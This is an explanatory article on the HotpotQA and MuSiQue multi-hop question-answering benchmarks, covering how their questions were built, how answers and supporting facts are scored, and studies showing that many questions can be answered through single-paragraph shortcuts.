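# HotpotQA and MuSiQue: how multi-hop question answering is used to test reasoning depth

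## What is a multi-hop question, and how is an answer scored?

Multi-hop question answering requires a system to combine facts from two or more pieces of text to answer one question. Researchers use it to test whether a system can reason in steps rather than just find a sentence that resembles the question. The benchmark *HOTPOTQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) has about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote from Wikipedia articles, nearly all of them meant to take two steps. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) followed with about 25,000 questions of two, three or four steps. Both benchmarks remain in use, for example in *LMMR* (2026), a study of memory retrieval for small language models.

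Yang and colleagues explain multi-hop questions with the example "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" Someone who does not know the answer must first find out that the singer and songwriter is Thom Yorke, then look up his date of birth, 7 October 1968. Each step is a hop, a reasoning step that takes a fact from a text or from memory and that the answer depends on. Thom Yorke is the bridge entity, the unnamed person, place or thing that answers one hop and that the reader needs to pose the next. "Who is the singer and songwriter of Radiohead?" and "When was Thom Yorke born?" are sub-questions, each covering one hop. The ordered list of sub-questions, with their dependencies, is the question's decomposition. The question's chain length is the number of hops its makers meant it to require, which here is two.

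A single-hop question needs only one step. The standard collection is *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), built from 536 Wikipedia articles. One of its questions, "What causes precipitation to fall?", is paired with a paragraph in which precipitation "falls under gravity". The question isn't trivial, because the reader has to see that "under" marks a cause and not a place, but one sentence contains everything needed to answer it.

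The line between single-hop and multi-hop questions is not sharp. When Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled 192 of their own questions by hand, they judged that 13.6% required combining several sentences. Whether that counts as a second hop depends on what counts as a separate piece of text. In *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022) call the term "hop" ambiguous because some datasets count a move between documents, while others count a move between sections of one long document. They require the answer to follow from at least two "contexts" but don't specify how large a context is. In HotpotQA and MuSiQue, a context is a paragraph, and the facts needed to answer a question are supposed to be in different paragraphs.

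HotpotQA also contains comparison questions, which have no bridge entity, such as "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" The reader can look up the two players in either order, since neither fact helps to find the other. Longer questions can be plain chains or mix the two patterns. MuSiQue's "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" is a plain chain of three hops: Giles died in Belfast, Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. Another three-hop question in MuSiQue mixes the patterns. One sub-question establishes that McDonaldization takes its name from McDonald's, and another that the village of Horndean is in England. The third, when the first McDonald's opened in England (1974), needs both answers. Although both questions have three hops, the McDonald's question never requires a system to carry a result through more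 than two consecutive steps.

### With paragraphs, with a search, or from memory

Researchers using these benchmarks can pose the same question under quite different conditions, but they most often give the system a fixed set of paragraphs. The benchmark marks some as gold paragraphs, meaning that they contain a fact needed for the answer. The rest are distractor paragraphs, which the answer does not need. HotpotQA's version, called the distractor setting, shuffles two gold paragraphs with eight distractors on similar subjects. MuSiQue supplies twenty paragraphs, of which two to four are gold. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) uses both benchmarks in this form, but its 12,000-character limit on MuSiQue's texts changed the test by removing at least one gold paragraph from 171 of the 2,000 questions in its main experiments.

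One HotpotQA question is about a 1979 film of a Shakespeare play, and identifies the film only through one of its actors, the English poet who wrote "Whale Nation". In *TASR*, Kieback, Amadasun and colleagues (2026) ranked the question's ten paragraphs by how well they matched it and gave a language model one more in each round, up to five. With only the paragraph on the poet, Heathcote Williams, the model answered "Titus Andronicus". When the paragraph on the film was added, the model correctly changed its answer to "The Tempest".

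In the second arrangement, the system has to find the paragraphs itself. HotpotQA's full-wiki setting requires it to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million of them. On the development questions, the system that Yang and colleagues built in 2018 scored 63.6 on F1, a measure of word overlap explained below, when it received only the two gold paragraphs. It scored 58.3 when the eight distractors were added and 34.4 when it had to search all the opening paragraphs.

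Most of that last drop came from questions with a bridge entity, where the score fell from 59.1 to 30.4. Comparison questions lost only about four points. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the search. A comparison question usually names both of the things to look up, whereas "the singer and songwriter of Radiohead" doesn't name Thom Yorke, so a search engine may not fetch his article. A low score in this setting may therefore mean that the system never retrieved the facts, rather than that it couldn't combine them. The same difficulty appears in a milder form with smaller collections. *AB-RAG* (2026) found that its search tools had almost no room to improve results when choosing among about ten HotpotQA passages, but did have room when choosing among several thousand.

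In the third arrangement, called closed-book, the system gets only the question. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) uses the name for tests of what a language model has stored during training, and *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) tests five models this way on HotpotQA questions. (Mavi and colleagues use a similar term, "closed-domain", for the arrangement with a fixed set of paragraphs.) Closed-book runs also help check the other two arrangements, because a model that can name Thom Yorke's birthday unaided may not be using the paragraphs when it has them. Kieback and colleagues run the same 300 HotpotQA questions closed-book, with the ten paragraphs, and with a search of Wikipedia.

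A HotpotQA score therefore means little without its setting. *LMMR* lists the answering model, search method and question subset beside each earlier result. One method in its list, IRCoT, alternates between writing a reasoning step and searching for more text. With GPT-3, it scored 60.7 F1 on 500 HotpotQA questions and 58.5 on the bridge questions alone.

### Exact match and F1

Both benchmarks take their answer scoring from SQuAD. Exact match is the share of answers that are identical to a reference answer after both are normalized. HotpotQA's scoring script, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, lowercases both strings and removes punctuation, extra spaces, and the words "a", "an" and "the". "The Tempest." and "tempest" therefore count as the same answer, while "The Tempest (1979 film)" gets an exact match score of zero against either.

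F1 gives partial credit. The script treats the given answer and the reference as unordered collections of words and counts the words they share. Precision, P, is the shared words as a fraction of the given answer; recall, R, is the shared words as a fraction of the reference. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the reference answer to the Radiohead question is "7 October 1968" and a system answers "October 1968". Both words in the system's answer are in the reference, so P = 2/2 = 1. The answer contains two of the reference's three words, so R = 2/3. F1 is then (2 × 1 × 2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8, usually written as 80, while the exact match score is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the highest score against any of them is used. The benchmark's score is the average over all questions.

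F1 measures word overlap, not meaning, so a false answer can score higher than a true but incomplete one. If the reference is "7 October 1968", the answer "1968" gets 50, while "7 October 1978" gets 67 because it shares two of the three words. HotpotQA's script gives no partial credit on yes/no questions, where anything but the bare word scores zero, including "yes, they are". Exact match can be too strict. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, found that systems scored zero for "1986 to 2013" when the reference was "from 1986 to 2013". People also lose marks over wording. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one person's SQuAD answers against other people's, the result was 77.0 on exact match and 86.8 on F1, mostly because of inessential words ("monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough"). A difference of a few points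 between two systems can therefore result from how they phrase their answers.

### Scoring the evidence as well

HotpotQA asks for more than an answer. Its crowd workers also marked the supporting facts, the sentences necessary to reach the answer, and a system can submit its own list of such sentences for comparison. (MuSiQue marks whole paragraphs instead.) Precision and recall work here as they do for words: what fraction of the sentences the system chose are on the workers' list, and what fraction of that list it found. Yang and colleagues then combine the two tasks by multiplying:

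$$P^{joint}=P^{ans}P^{sup},\qquad R^{joint}=R^{ans}R^{sup},\qquad \text{joint }F_1=\frac{2P^{joint}R^{joint}}{P^{joint}+R^{joint}}$$

The HotpotQA paper opens with a question asking for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the album "Apple" came out. The bridge entity is the singer Andrew Wood, the answer is Malfunkshun, and the crowd workers marked five supporting sentences. Suppose a system answers "the band Malfunkshun" and picks four sentences, three of them correct. Scoring ignores "the", which leaves two words, one of them correct, so answer precision is 0.5 and answer recall is 1. For the sentences, precision is 3/4 and recall is 3/5. Joint precision is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, joint recall is 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, and joint F1 is 2 × 0.375 × 0.6 / (0.375 + 0.6), or about 46%. The F1 scores for the answer and the sentences are each about 67%.

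The script computes joint F1 for each question and then averages the results, so you can't calculate a system's joint F1 from its average answer and supporting-fact scores. In the distractor setting, the 2018 system had an answer F1 of 59.0, a supporting-fact F1 of 66.6 and a joint F1 of 41.4 on the test questions. Its joint exact match, which requires both the answer and the list of supporting facts to be exactly right, was 12.0. The crowd workers reached a joint F1 of 82.6 on a sample of 1,000 questions.

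A high joint F1 is harder to get by luck than a high answer F1, but joint F1 still falls short of measuring reasoning. The list of sentences it scores has no order and does not record what the system concluded from any of them. Mavi and colleagues report a proposal by Inoue and others that would come closer by requiring the derivation itself, written as a series of small statements that each relate two entities.

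### Why vary the number of hops, and why look behind the answer?

A benchmark that measures depth of reasoning needs questions of different depths. Trivedi and colleagues argue for this as follows. If a system gets any single hop right with probability p, and success on each hop is independent of the others, as they assume for simplicity, then it answers a k-hop question correctly with probability at most p^k. With p = 0.8, that limit is 64% for two hops, 51% for three and 41% for four. If the same system instead ignores everything except the last sub-question, and guesses that one correctly without the earlier answers with probability r, its chance of success is r regardless of the number of hops.

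Measuring accuracy at several chain lengths therefore helps show whether a system is reasoning through every hop. A system that does so should become less accurate as k grows, while one that uses a shortcut should stay level. In the example, a shortcut that works half the time is less accurate than working through every hop at two hops but more accurate at four, so a benchmark's makers have to keep r lower as their questions get longer. A flat line near the top of the scale could come from either kind of system, though, because at p = 0.99 a system that works through every hop falls only from 98% at two hops to 96% at four. HotpotQA has almost nothing but two-hop questions, so it measures accuracy at only one chain length, while MuSiQue measures it at three.

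A correct final answer does not show whether a system worked through both steps of a question. To test this, Tang and colleagues split 1,000 HotpotQA questions into two sub-questions each, checked the results by hand, and gave three leading systems of the time both the original questions and the sub-questions. One original question asks in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film that stars Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. One system correctly answered 1999, but when asked which film that was, it said "True Lies" instead of "End of Days". The band's name appears near "1999" in one of the paragraphs, and Tang and colleagues suggest that matching those words was enough to find the answer.

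Depending on the system, 49.8% to 60.4% of the questions answered correctly had at least one sub-question that the system got wrong. Part of this is due to the strictness of exact match. Under the looser standard that Tang and colleagues also applied, which accepts near-identical wording, their counts give roughly 38% to 49%. Some of the remaining failures may also be due to phrasing, since a system trained on long questions might get a short one wrong because of how it is worded. But by far the most common failure was a wrong answer to the first sub-question with a right answer to the second, which is what one would expect from systems that go straight to the last hop. *Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering* (2022) similarly found that, in models that write their answers freely, success on the whole question correlated most closely with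 success on the last hop.

A model can also answer each part of a question correctly and still get the whole question wrong. *CaKE* (2025), a study of how to edit facts stored in language models, describes models that can state that Dostoyevsky was a citizen of Russia and that the capital of Russia is Moscow, but fail when asked for the capital of Dostoyevsky's country of citizenship. Among the questions that Tang and colleagues split, each system got both halves right and the whole wrong 3% to 5% of the time.

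## How was HotpotQA built, and what does it ask of a system?

Yang and colleagues wanted questions that need two texts and that people had written freely in ordinary language. Earlier multi-hop collections such as QAngaroo and ComplexWebQuestions took their chains of facts from knowledge bases, which are databases of relations between entities, so they could ask only about the relations stored there. In pilot studies, giving crowd workers some paragraphs and asking for a question that combined them failed, because most sets of paragraphs don't allow a meaningful multi-hop question. Much of the work on HotpotQA therefore went into choosing pairs of paragraphs that do.

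### From hyperlinks to questions

Yang and colleagues used only the first paragraph of each article in a copy of English Wikipedia dated 1 October 2017, because first paragraphs tend to contain many of the facts worth asking about. They then built a directed graph with an edge (*a*, *b*) wherever the first paragraph of article *a* links to article *b*. A link usually means that the paragraph states a relation between the two subjects, and it also identifies which person or place a name refers to. With Radiohead as *a* and Thom Yorke as *b*, a worker could write the question about the singer's date of birth.

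Some linked articles make poor bridges. Many articles link to a country but have little in common with it, and crowd workers struggle to ask meaningful questions about technical subjects such as the internet protocol IPv4. Yang and colleagues therefore curated 591 categories from Wikipedia's lists of popular pages, checked sample pairs from each by hand, and drew their bridge articles from the categories where a multi-hop question was usually possible.

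For comparison questions, HotpotQA compiled 42 lists of similar things from Wikipedia, such as the highest mountains on Earth, and drew two entries at random from the same list.

The collection program chose a bridge pair 75% of the time and a comparison pair the other 25%. For half of the comparison pairs, it prompted the worker to write a yes/no question, because some comparison questions can be answered from a single article. "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" requires only the article on Iron Maiden, whereas "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?" requires both articles.

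Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then read the two paragraphs and wrote a question that was supposed to require both. They had to use complete names so that most questions would make sense to someone who had not seen the paragraphs. They could connect the two texts however they liked. For example, the Malfunkshun question draws on the articles about an album and the band Mother Love Bone, but neither article is about its bridge entity, the singer Andrew Wood. Yang and colleagues paid bonuses to encourage good and efficient work, but both bonus schemes rewarded workers for the number of questions they produced.

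Finally, the workers marked the supporting facts. *XHotpotQA* (Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2026), which presents a version of the benchmark that mixes 24 languages, counts 18,005 of these in the 7,405 development questions, or about 2.4 per question. A question can have more marked sentences than hops. The Malfunkshun question, for example, has five marked sentences and two hops. A few labels are wrong, including one that points to sentence 902 of a paragraph that has no such sentence.

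HotpotQA asks for supporting facts as well as an answer, which is meant to make a system's reasoning visible, but a system can score points for supporting facts that explain little. In *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020) describe a system that answers correctly and gets half marks for its supporting facts, although they omit the sentence containing the answer. They also showed 40 people the output of three systems on 25 questions and asked whether each answer was right. Ranking the systems by joint F1 gave the reverse of ranking them by how well people could judge their answers.

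### What kinds of reasoning the questions need

To find out what the workers had produced, Yang and colleagues classified 100 questions from the development and test sets by hand.

| What the question requires | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a bridge entity, then a fact about it | 42% | "Which team does the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP play for?" |
| A comparison of two entities | 27% | "Did LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members?" |
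| Finding the entity that has several properties | 15% | "Which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates was nicknamed 'The Cobra'?" |
| Inferring a property through a bridge entity | 6% | "What city is the Marine Air Control Group 28 located in?" |
| Other reasoning with more than two supporting facts | 2% | See below |
| Only one of the two paragraphs | 6% | |
| Unanswerable | 2% | |

The Diamond Head question is a chain, like the Radiohead one. The article on the 2015 basketball tournament names Buddy Hield as its most valuable player, and the article on Hield says he plays for the Sacramento Kings. A system has to identify Hield before it can look up his team.

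The comparison involves two rock bands, LostAlone and Guster, whose articles each list three members. The system has to count the names in each article and check whether the counts match. Other comparisons involve dates or nationalities. The extra work comes at the end, when the system combines the two results.

The Pirates question describes its answer in two ways, as a former Pirate and as someone with a particular nickname. One article lists several former Pirates, including Dave Parker, and the other gives Parker's nickname. In principle, a reader could list everyone who fits each description and find who is on both lists. As with a comparison question, neither search depends on the other's result.

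The Marine question doesn't mention its bridge entity, even indirectly. One article places a Marine squadron at the Cherry Point air station, and the other places Cherry Point in Havelock, North Carolina. To answer the question, the system has to assume that the group it asks about shares the squadron's location, which is reasonable for military units but not guaranteed by the texts.

One question in the "other" category asks which other towns merged into the ward that gave the Japanese retailer Yodobashi Camera its name. The answer is a list of three towns, and finding it requires more than two facts, but they all come from the same two paragraphs.

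The first and fourth rows of the table add up to 48%, so only about half of the sampled questions pass through a bridge entity as in the Radiohead example. Comparisons and overlapping descriptions make up another 42%. The sample is small, and chance alone could move the 42% for simple chains by about ten points either way. Even so, an overall HotpotQA score clearly mixes questions in which one step feeds the next with questions that combine two separate findings. The share of questions that need only one step depends on who is judging, and later studies put it much higher than 6%.

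### Easy, medium and hard

HotpotQA has 112,779 questions, each with a difficulty label. These labels don't refer to the number of hops.

Yang and colleagues first tried to separate out questions that needed only one paragraph. They read roughly three to ten questions from each of the most productive workers, who had written more than 70% of the data. If an overwhelming share of a worker's sample needed only one paragraph, they put all of that worker's questions in the "easy" group, which ended up with 18,089 questions. The label therefore depends on who wrote a question, and they did not check the less productive workers' questions this way.

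To sort the rest, Yang and colleagues split the questions into three parts and tested a model on each part after training it on the other two. The model answered 56,814 of the remaining questions (60%) correctly with high confidence, and these became the "medium" group. The other 37,876 became the "hard" group.

| Group | Questions | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18,089 | Training |
| Medium | 56,814 | Training |
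| Hard | 15,661 | Training |
| Hard | 7,405 | Development |
| Hard | 7,405 | Test, distractor setting |
| Hard | 7,405 | Test, full-wiki setting |

(Hugging Face's *hotpot qa*, a downloadable copy of the data, has 90,447 training questions, 117 fewer than this table implies.)

The development and test sets therefore contain only questions that a 2018 model did not answer both correctly and with high confidence. The model may have answered some of them correctly but with less confidence, which helps explain how a similar model could still get an exact match on 44% of the development questions.

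The hard questions do not require deeper reasoning than the medium ones. When Yang and colleagues checked samples by hand, 93.3% of medium questions and 92.0% of development questions were multi-hop. The samples differed most clearly in the type of reasoning required. Questions that involve matching several descriptions to one entity, like the one about the Pirates, made up 32% of the medium sample but only 15% of the development sample. The model was evidently better at these than at other kinds of question, so filtering out the questions it answered successfully removed many of them. Comparing medium with hard questions would mostly show which questions suited one 2018 model, and could not replace a comparison of short reasoning chains with long ones.

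### Two ways to supply the text

For the distractor setting, Yang and colleagues found the eight extra paragraphs by searching Wikipedia with the question. The search ranked paragraphs by the words and word pairs they shared with the question, giving more weight to rarer words and pairs. The distractors therefore tend to look relevant. A search with the Diamond Head question would probably bring up other years of the same tournament. Barati and colleagues found that 7,345 of the development questions have the full ten paragraphs, while the other 60 have between two and nine.

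The full-wiki setting has its own test questions because reusing those from the distractor setting would let people narrow the search to ten paragraphs that include the gold ones.

A bridge question often doesn't name its second article, so the system in *Answering Complex Open-domain Questions Through Iterative Query Generation* (Qi, Lin and colleagues, 2019) searches twice. When asked which novel by the author of "Armada" Steven Spielberg will adapt as a film, it can first find the article on "Armada", which names Ernest Cline as the author, and then search for Cline.

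To measure how much this could help, Qi and colleagues compared a single search using the question with two searches using ideal queries derived from the gold paragraphs. Each method returned ten paragraphs in total. The ideal queries improved retrieval of the first gold paragraph by 6.7% and of the second by 49.1%. Full-wiki bridge questions thus test whether a system can use one finding to decide what to look for next, which the distractor setting doesn't require because it supplies both gold paragraphs.

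Answers in both settings are based on Wikipedia as it was in October 2017. Hield left the Kings in 2022, so a system that reads his current article would give an answer that counts as wrong. Another group, which included two of HotpotQA's creators, matched the questions to Wikipedia as of August 2020 and had to drop 18,649 of them because the articles had disappeared or changed too much to support the answers.

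### The 2018 baseline and the human score

Yang and colleagues tested a neural network that was close to the best available for SQuAD. It read the ten paragraphs as one long text and chose "yes", "no" or a stretch of that text as its answer. Its design did not require it to reason in two steps. It scored 58.3 F1 on the development questions with distractors and 34.4 in the full-wiki setting.

The full-wiki search used only the original question, and it included about 56% of gold paragraphs in the ten that the model read. Even when the model received only the sentences that workers had marked as supporting facts, it scored just 67.0, so finding the right text was not the only problem.

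People did much better, with an F1 of 91.4 on a sample of 1,000 development and test questions. This isn't directly comparable with the model's 58.3, because Yang and colleagues collected answers from at least three more workers for each question in the sample and counted whichever reference answer gave the highest score. On the same 1,000 questions, the model scored 69.0 with distractors, probably in large part because its answers were also compared with several references.

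The "human" in this comparison was the worker who had written the question while looking at the two gold paragraphs. The human score of 91.4 therefore measures how closely other workers agreed with the worker who wrote the question, not how well a newcomer would do with ten paragraphs or all of Wikipedia. The fairest comparison is with the model's score when it received only the gold paragraphs, which was 74.7, almost 17 points lower.

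These scores are now out of date. *GRASP* (2026), a search system built on a language model, reaches 77.2 F1 on a smaller collection of passages. The paper describes HotpotQA as "increasingly viewed as a near-solved dataset".

### A test at a single depth

Because workers wrote every question from two paragraphs, HotpotQA can test whether a system joins facts but cannot show how its performance changes as questions require more hops. A score of 64% could come from a system that gets each of the two hops right 80% of the time, or from one that skips the first hop and guesses the last correctly 64% of the time. Telling the two apart by accuracy would require questions with more hops.

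*A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) states that HotpotQA contains only two-hop questions. That is right if a hop means a move between paragraphs, apart from the few questions that need only one paragraph. But the amount of reasoning within those paragraphs varies. For example, one question asks how many copies were sold of the book containing the character that the toad *Ingerophrynus gollum* is named after. The reader has to connect the toad to Gollum, Gollum to "The Lord of the Rings", and the book to its sales of 150 million copies. The article on the toad supplies the first two of these three connections. HotpotQA has no label that separates such questions from simpler ones.

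The fixed length also influenced system design. The 2019 system that searched for "Armada" and then for Ernest Cline used a separately trained component to write the query for each step. Qi, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Answering Open-Domain Questions of Varying Reasoning Steps from Text*, objected that real users don't say how many steps their questions need. They combined questions from SQuAD and HotpotQA with 530 new ones that require at least three Wikipedia pages. One of these asks how many counties are on the island where the novel featuring Daisy Buchanan is set. The reader has to go from Buchanan to "The Great Gatsby", from the novel to Long Island, and from Long Island to its four counties.

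Their system, which decided when to stop searching, scored 69.9 F1 on the HotpotQA questions and 39.6 on the new ones. The extra hop can't explain all of the difference, because the system had never trained on questions of this length, it had more pages to find, and different people had written the questions. Still, no one could have predicted its performance on longer chains from its HotpotQA score alone.

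Researchers can break down HotpotQA results by question type, but they need another benchmark to break down results by depth. *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026), which tests small language models that search for evidence, reports bridge and comparison questions separately for HotpotQA and uses MuSiQue to report results by number of hops.

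## Can HotpotQA questions be answered without taking both steps?

HotpotQA questions can often be answered without taking both steps. Yang and colleagues judged that only one of the two gold paragraphs was needed for 6 of the 100 questions they sampled. But the crowd workers who wrote the questions never saw the eight distractor paragraphs, so the procedure did not ensure that someone given all ten paragraphs would need both gold ones. In 2019, three groups of researchers reported that many questions can be answered more directly.

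### One paragraph, or one sentence, at a time

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a system that could not combine information from different paragraphs. They gave BERT, a language model, the question with one paragraph at a time. For each paragraph, BERT produced a candidate answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. The system returned the candidate from the paragraph with the lowest no-answer score.

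This system scored 67.1 F1 on the development questions with distractors. The best system on the public leaderboard at the time scored 69.8 on the test questions.

One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala was set up to protect. A reader is meant to identify the animal as the bonobo, then find its former name, the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs provided is about an animal, and the others are about nature reserves, islands and a French commune, so a reader can ignore the reserve and go straight to the right paragraph. The system seems to have relied heavily on cues like this. When Min and colleagues cut every question down to its first five words, counting from the question word (in this case, "What is the former name"), F1 fell only to 52.1.

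People can also answer many HotpotQA questions without both gold paragraphs. Min and colleagues gave 200 bridge questions to graduate students in language processing. Those who had all ten paragraphs scored 87.4 F1. Another group, who had the eight distractors and only the gold paragraph containing the answer, scored 82.1. The students could presumably take two steps, so a high score with one gold paragraph is stronger evidence that many questions don't require both steps than that the reader can't take them.

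To find out why one paragraph was so often enough, Min and colleagues classified 100 bridge questions by hand, taking the distractors into account.

| Type of bridge question | Share | What the example asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both steps | 27% | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline was a psychology professor |
| Weak distractors | 35% | The government position of the actress who played Corliss Archer in "Kiss and Tell" |
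| Redundant evidence | 26% | The founder of Kaiser Ventures, also described as the father of modern American shipbuilding |
| Asks for a single fact | 8% | The release date of an album by the band Poison |
| Wrong or ambiguous answer | 4% | |

The Hefferline question needs both steps because the distractors mention several universities. In the Corliss Archer question, only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government position, so the film doesn't matter, though it might with other distractors. The Kaiser question would take only one step with any distractors, because the company had only one founder and the rest of the description is superfluous.

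Comparison questions are harder to answer from one article. Min and colleagues sorted them with automatic rules and found that 45% always need both articles, such as "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?" Another 36% sometimes do. For "Are Hot Rod and the Memory of Our People both magazines?", one article is enough if its subject turns out not to be a magazine. The one-paragraph system scored 54.5 and 56.2 F1 on these two groups, close to what guessing between two options would achieve. It scored 70.5 on the 17% that need only one article, such as "Which writer was from England, Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers?"

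Comparisons make up about a fifth of the development questions. Combining the bridge and comparison figures suggests that between 31% and 38% of all development questions need both gold paragraphs when the usual distractors are present. This estimate is rough because the bridge sample had only 100 questions, but it is far below the 92% that Yang and colleagues found.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a more restricted system, which scored each sentence against the question separately and had to pick one that contained the answer. It succeeded on 57.2% of the development questions, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. One question asks where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The bridge entity is the Oberoi Group, but the sentence "The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi" repeats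 so much of the question that a system can find it without knowing anything about the family. Picking the right sentence is easier than giving the answer, so 57.2% probably overstates what such a system could score on the actual task.

Chen and Durrett also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test by adding nine other names from the paragraphs to each correct answer. A system that saw only the question and the options chose correctly 68.0% of the time, and one that also read the paragraphs reached only 70.0%. The wrong options were picked at random, so many were probably the wrong type of answer, such as a person when the question asked for a city.

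All of these systems had been trained on HotpotQA and could have learned its regularities. Malon and Bai (2020), in *Generating Followup Questions for Interpretable Multi-hop Question Answering*, used a reader trained only on a later version of SQuAD. They selected 3,214 development questions with exactly two supporting facts and an answer that appears in only one of them. Given the original question and only the text containing the answer, the reader scored 34.9 F1. So a system can use at least some of the shortcuts without being trained on HotpotQA.

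Chen and Durrett recommended that builders of multi-hop benchmarks first test them with a system that can't combine texts. The paper that introduced *2WikiMultiHopQA*, *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020), reports such a test, in which a single-hop BERT model scored 8.7 F1 points lower on the new benchmark than on HotpotQA. MuSiQue's makers went further and designed the whole benchmark to keep the scores of such systems low.

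### Harder distractors

If weak distractors are the reason a third of the bridge questions can be answered in one step, better distractors should make both steps necessary. To test this, Min and colleagues retrieved 50 paragraphs for each question, using the same kind of search as Yang and colleagues, and kept the eight that their one-paragraph system rated most likely to contain the answer. Only about 10% of these were among the original distractors. With the new distractors, the system's F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8.

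But when Min and colleagues retrained the system on questions with distractors chosen in the same way, its score recovered to 60.1. It still couldn't combine information from two paragraphs, so it must have found other cues within single paragraphs. Using only distractors of the same type as the gold paragraphs, such as paragraphs about people when the gold ones were about people, lowered the original system's score to 40.7, but retraining raised it to 58.4.

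Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, wrote false distractor paragraphs instead of looking for better real ones. They had inspected 50 bridge questions and found that a reader could locate the answer to 26 of them by matching words in the question to one part of the text. One of their examples asks what Kasper Schmeichel's father was voted by the football body IFFHS in 1992. A reader is supposed to identify the father, Peter Schmeichel, and then find the award. But no distractor mentions an IFFHS vote for anyone else, so the words "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992" lead directly to "World's Best Goalkeeper".

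Jiang and Bansal's program copies the paragraph that contains the answer, replaces a word of the answer to give "World's Best Defender", and replaces the bridge entity with the title of an unrelated article. A reader who has identified the father can dismiss the copy because it is about someone else, but a reader who goes straight to the award now has two candidates. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 of the altered questions, and the false answer was not valid in any of them.

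With these paragraphs added, the exact-match score of a system like the 2018 baseline fell from 42.3 to 26.7. In 96.3% of the cases where the false paragraphs turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer overlapped with text in one of them. Training on altered questions raised the score to 37.7. This gain is harder to interpret than the recovery of Min and colleagues' system, because the baseline reads all ten paragraphs together and may have learned either to use the first hop or to recognise false paragraphs. To remove one clue that a paragraph was false, Jiang and Bansal added a real paragraph that mentions its title, which would otherwise appear nowhere else in the context.

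Two changes to the system made it somewhat harder to fool. A version that also had to mark the supporting facts lost 9 points instead of 16. Jiang and Bansal also built a version that reads in two stages and learns to identify the bridge entity in the first. Its initial score was higher, at 47.7, but it still lost 13 points, so giving a system two stages does not guarantee that it uses them as intended.

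Some questions can be answered in one step no matter which distractors are added. A single sentence about "The Babadook" names both its director and its producers, so it is enough to answer "Who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut?" Jiang and Bansal advise against making the last hop too specific. A question that asks "what government position" gives a word-matching system much less to match than one that includes details of the 1992 vote.

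In the full-wiki setting, where all of Wikipedia is a source of distractors, the one-paragraph system scored 38.4 F1, against 48.9 for the best system at the time. Most of its trouble was with search, as in Yang and colleagues' own full-wiki results. When Min and colleagues gave it 500 retrieved paragraphs instead of ten, its score hardly changed (39.1). Adding the two gold paragraphs to the 500 raised the score to 53.1, even though the system can't combine information across paragraphs. The full-wiki setting therefore hinders shortcuts mainly by making the right text harder to find, and gives less assurance that a system which already has both articles will use them together.

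### Disconnected reasoning

Experiments with deliberately limited systems show that a system can skip a step, but not that one which reads all ten paragraphs actually does so. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) made this objection to the earlier work in *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* and devised a test that can be applied to any system.

The test checks for disconnected reasoning, in which a system combines separate findings without using any of them to find another. One example is the question of which country became independent in the year the Cold War began. One paragraph dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another dates India's independence to the same year. A system reasons in a connected way if it uses the year from one paragraph to select the other. But if India's is the only independence date in the context, a system can pick India without checking when the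 Cold War started. It can also identify both supporting facts correctly by searching separately for a sentence about the Cold War and one about independence.

Call the question Q, the full set of paragraphs C and the two gold paragraphs f₁ and f₂. The test runs the system M twice, each time with one gold paragraph missing, and records its answer a and its confidence s:

$$(a_1,s_1)=M(Q,\;C\setminus\{f_2\}),\qquad (a_2,s_2)=M(Q,\;C\setminus\{f_1\})$$

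The test then takes whichever answer has the higher confidence. If that answer is right, the system could have answered the question by disconnected reasoning, because it never had both facts at once. For questions with more than two facts, the test tries every way of dividing them into two groups (seven ways for four facts), and a right answer from any one division is enough.

Trivedi and colleagues estimate how much of a system's score could come from disconnected reasoning, which means answering without connecting the paragraphs. For each question, they take the lower of the system's normal F1 and its F1 on the test for disconnected reasoning, then average over all the questions. XLNet, a 2019 language model, had a normal score of 71.9, of which 54.4 points were obtainable by disconnected reasoning. That leaves 17.5 points for joining facts. The much weaker 2018 baseline had about the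 same number of points left, so nearly all the apparent progress between the two systems was in answering without connecting the paragraphs.

As a check, Trivedi and colleagues ran the test on a version of XLNet that reads only one paragraph at a time. Its score on the test was almost identical to its normal score, as expected for a model that cannot combine information from different paragraphs.

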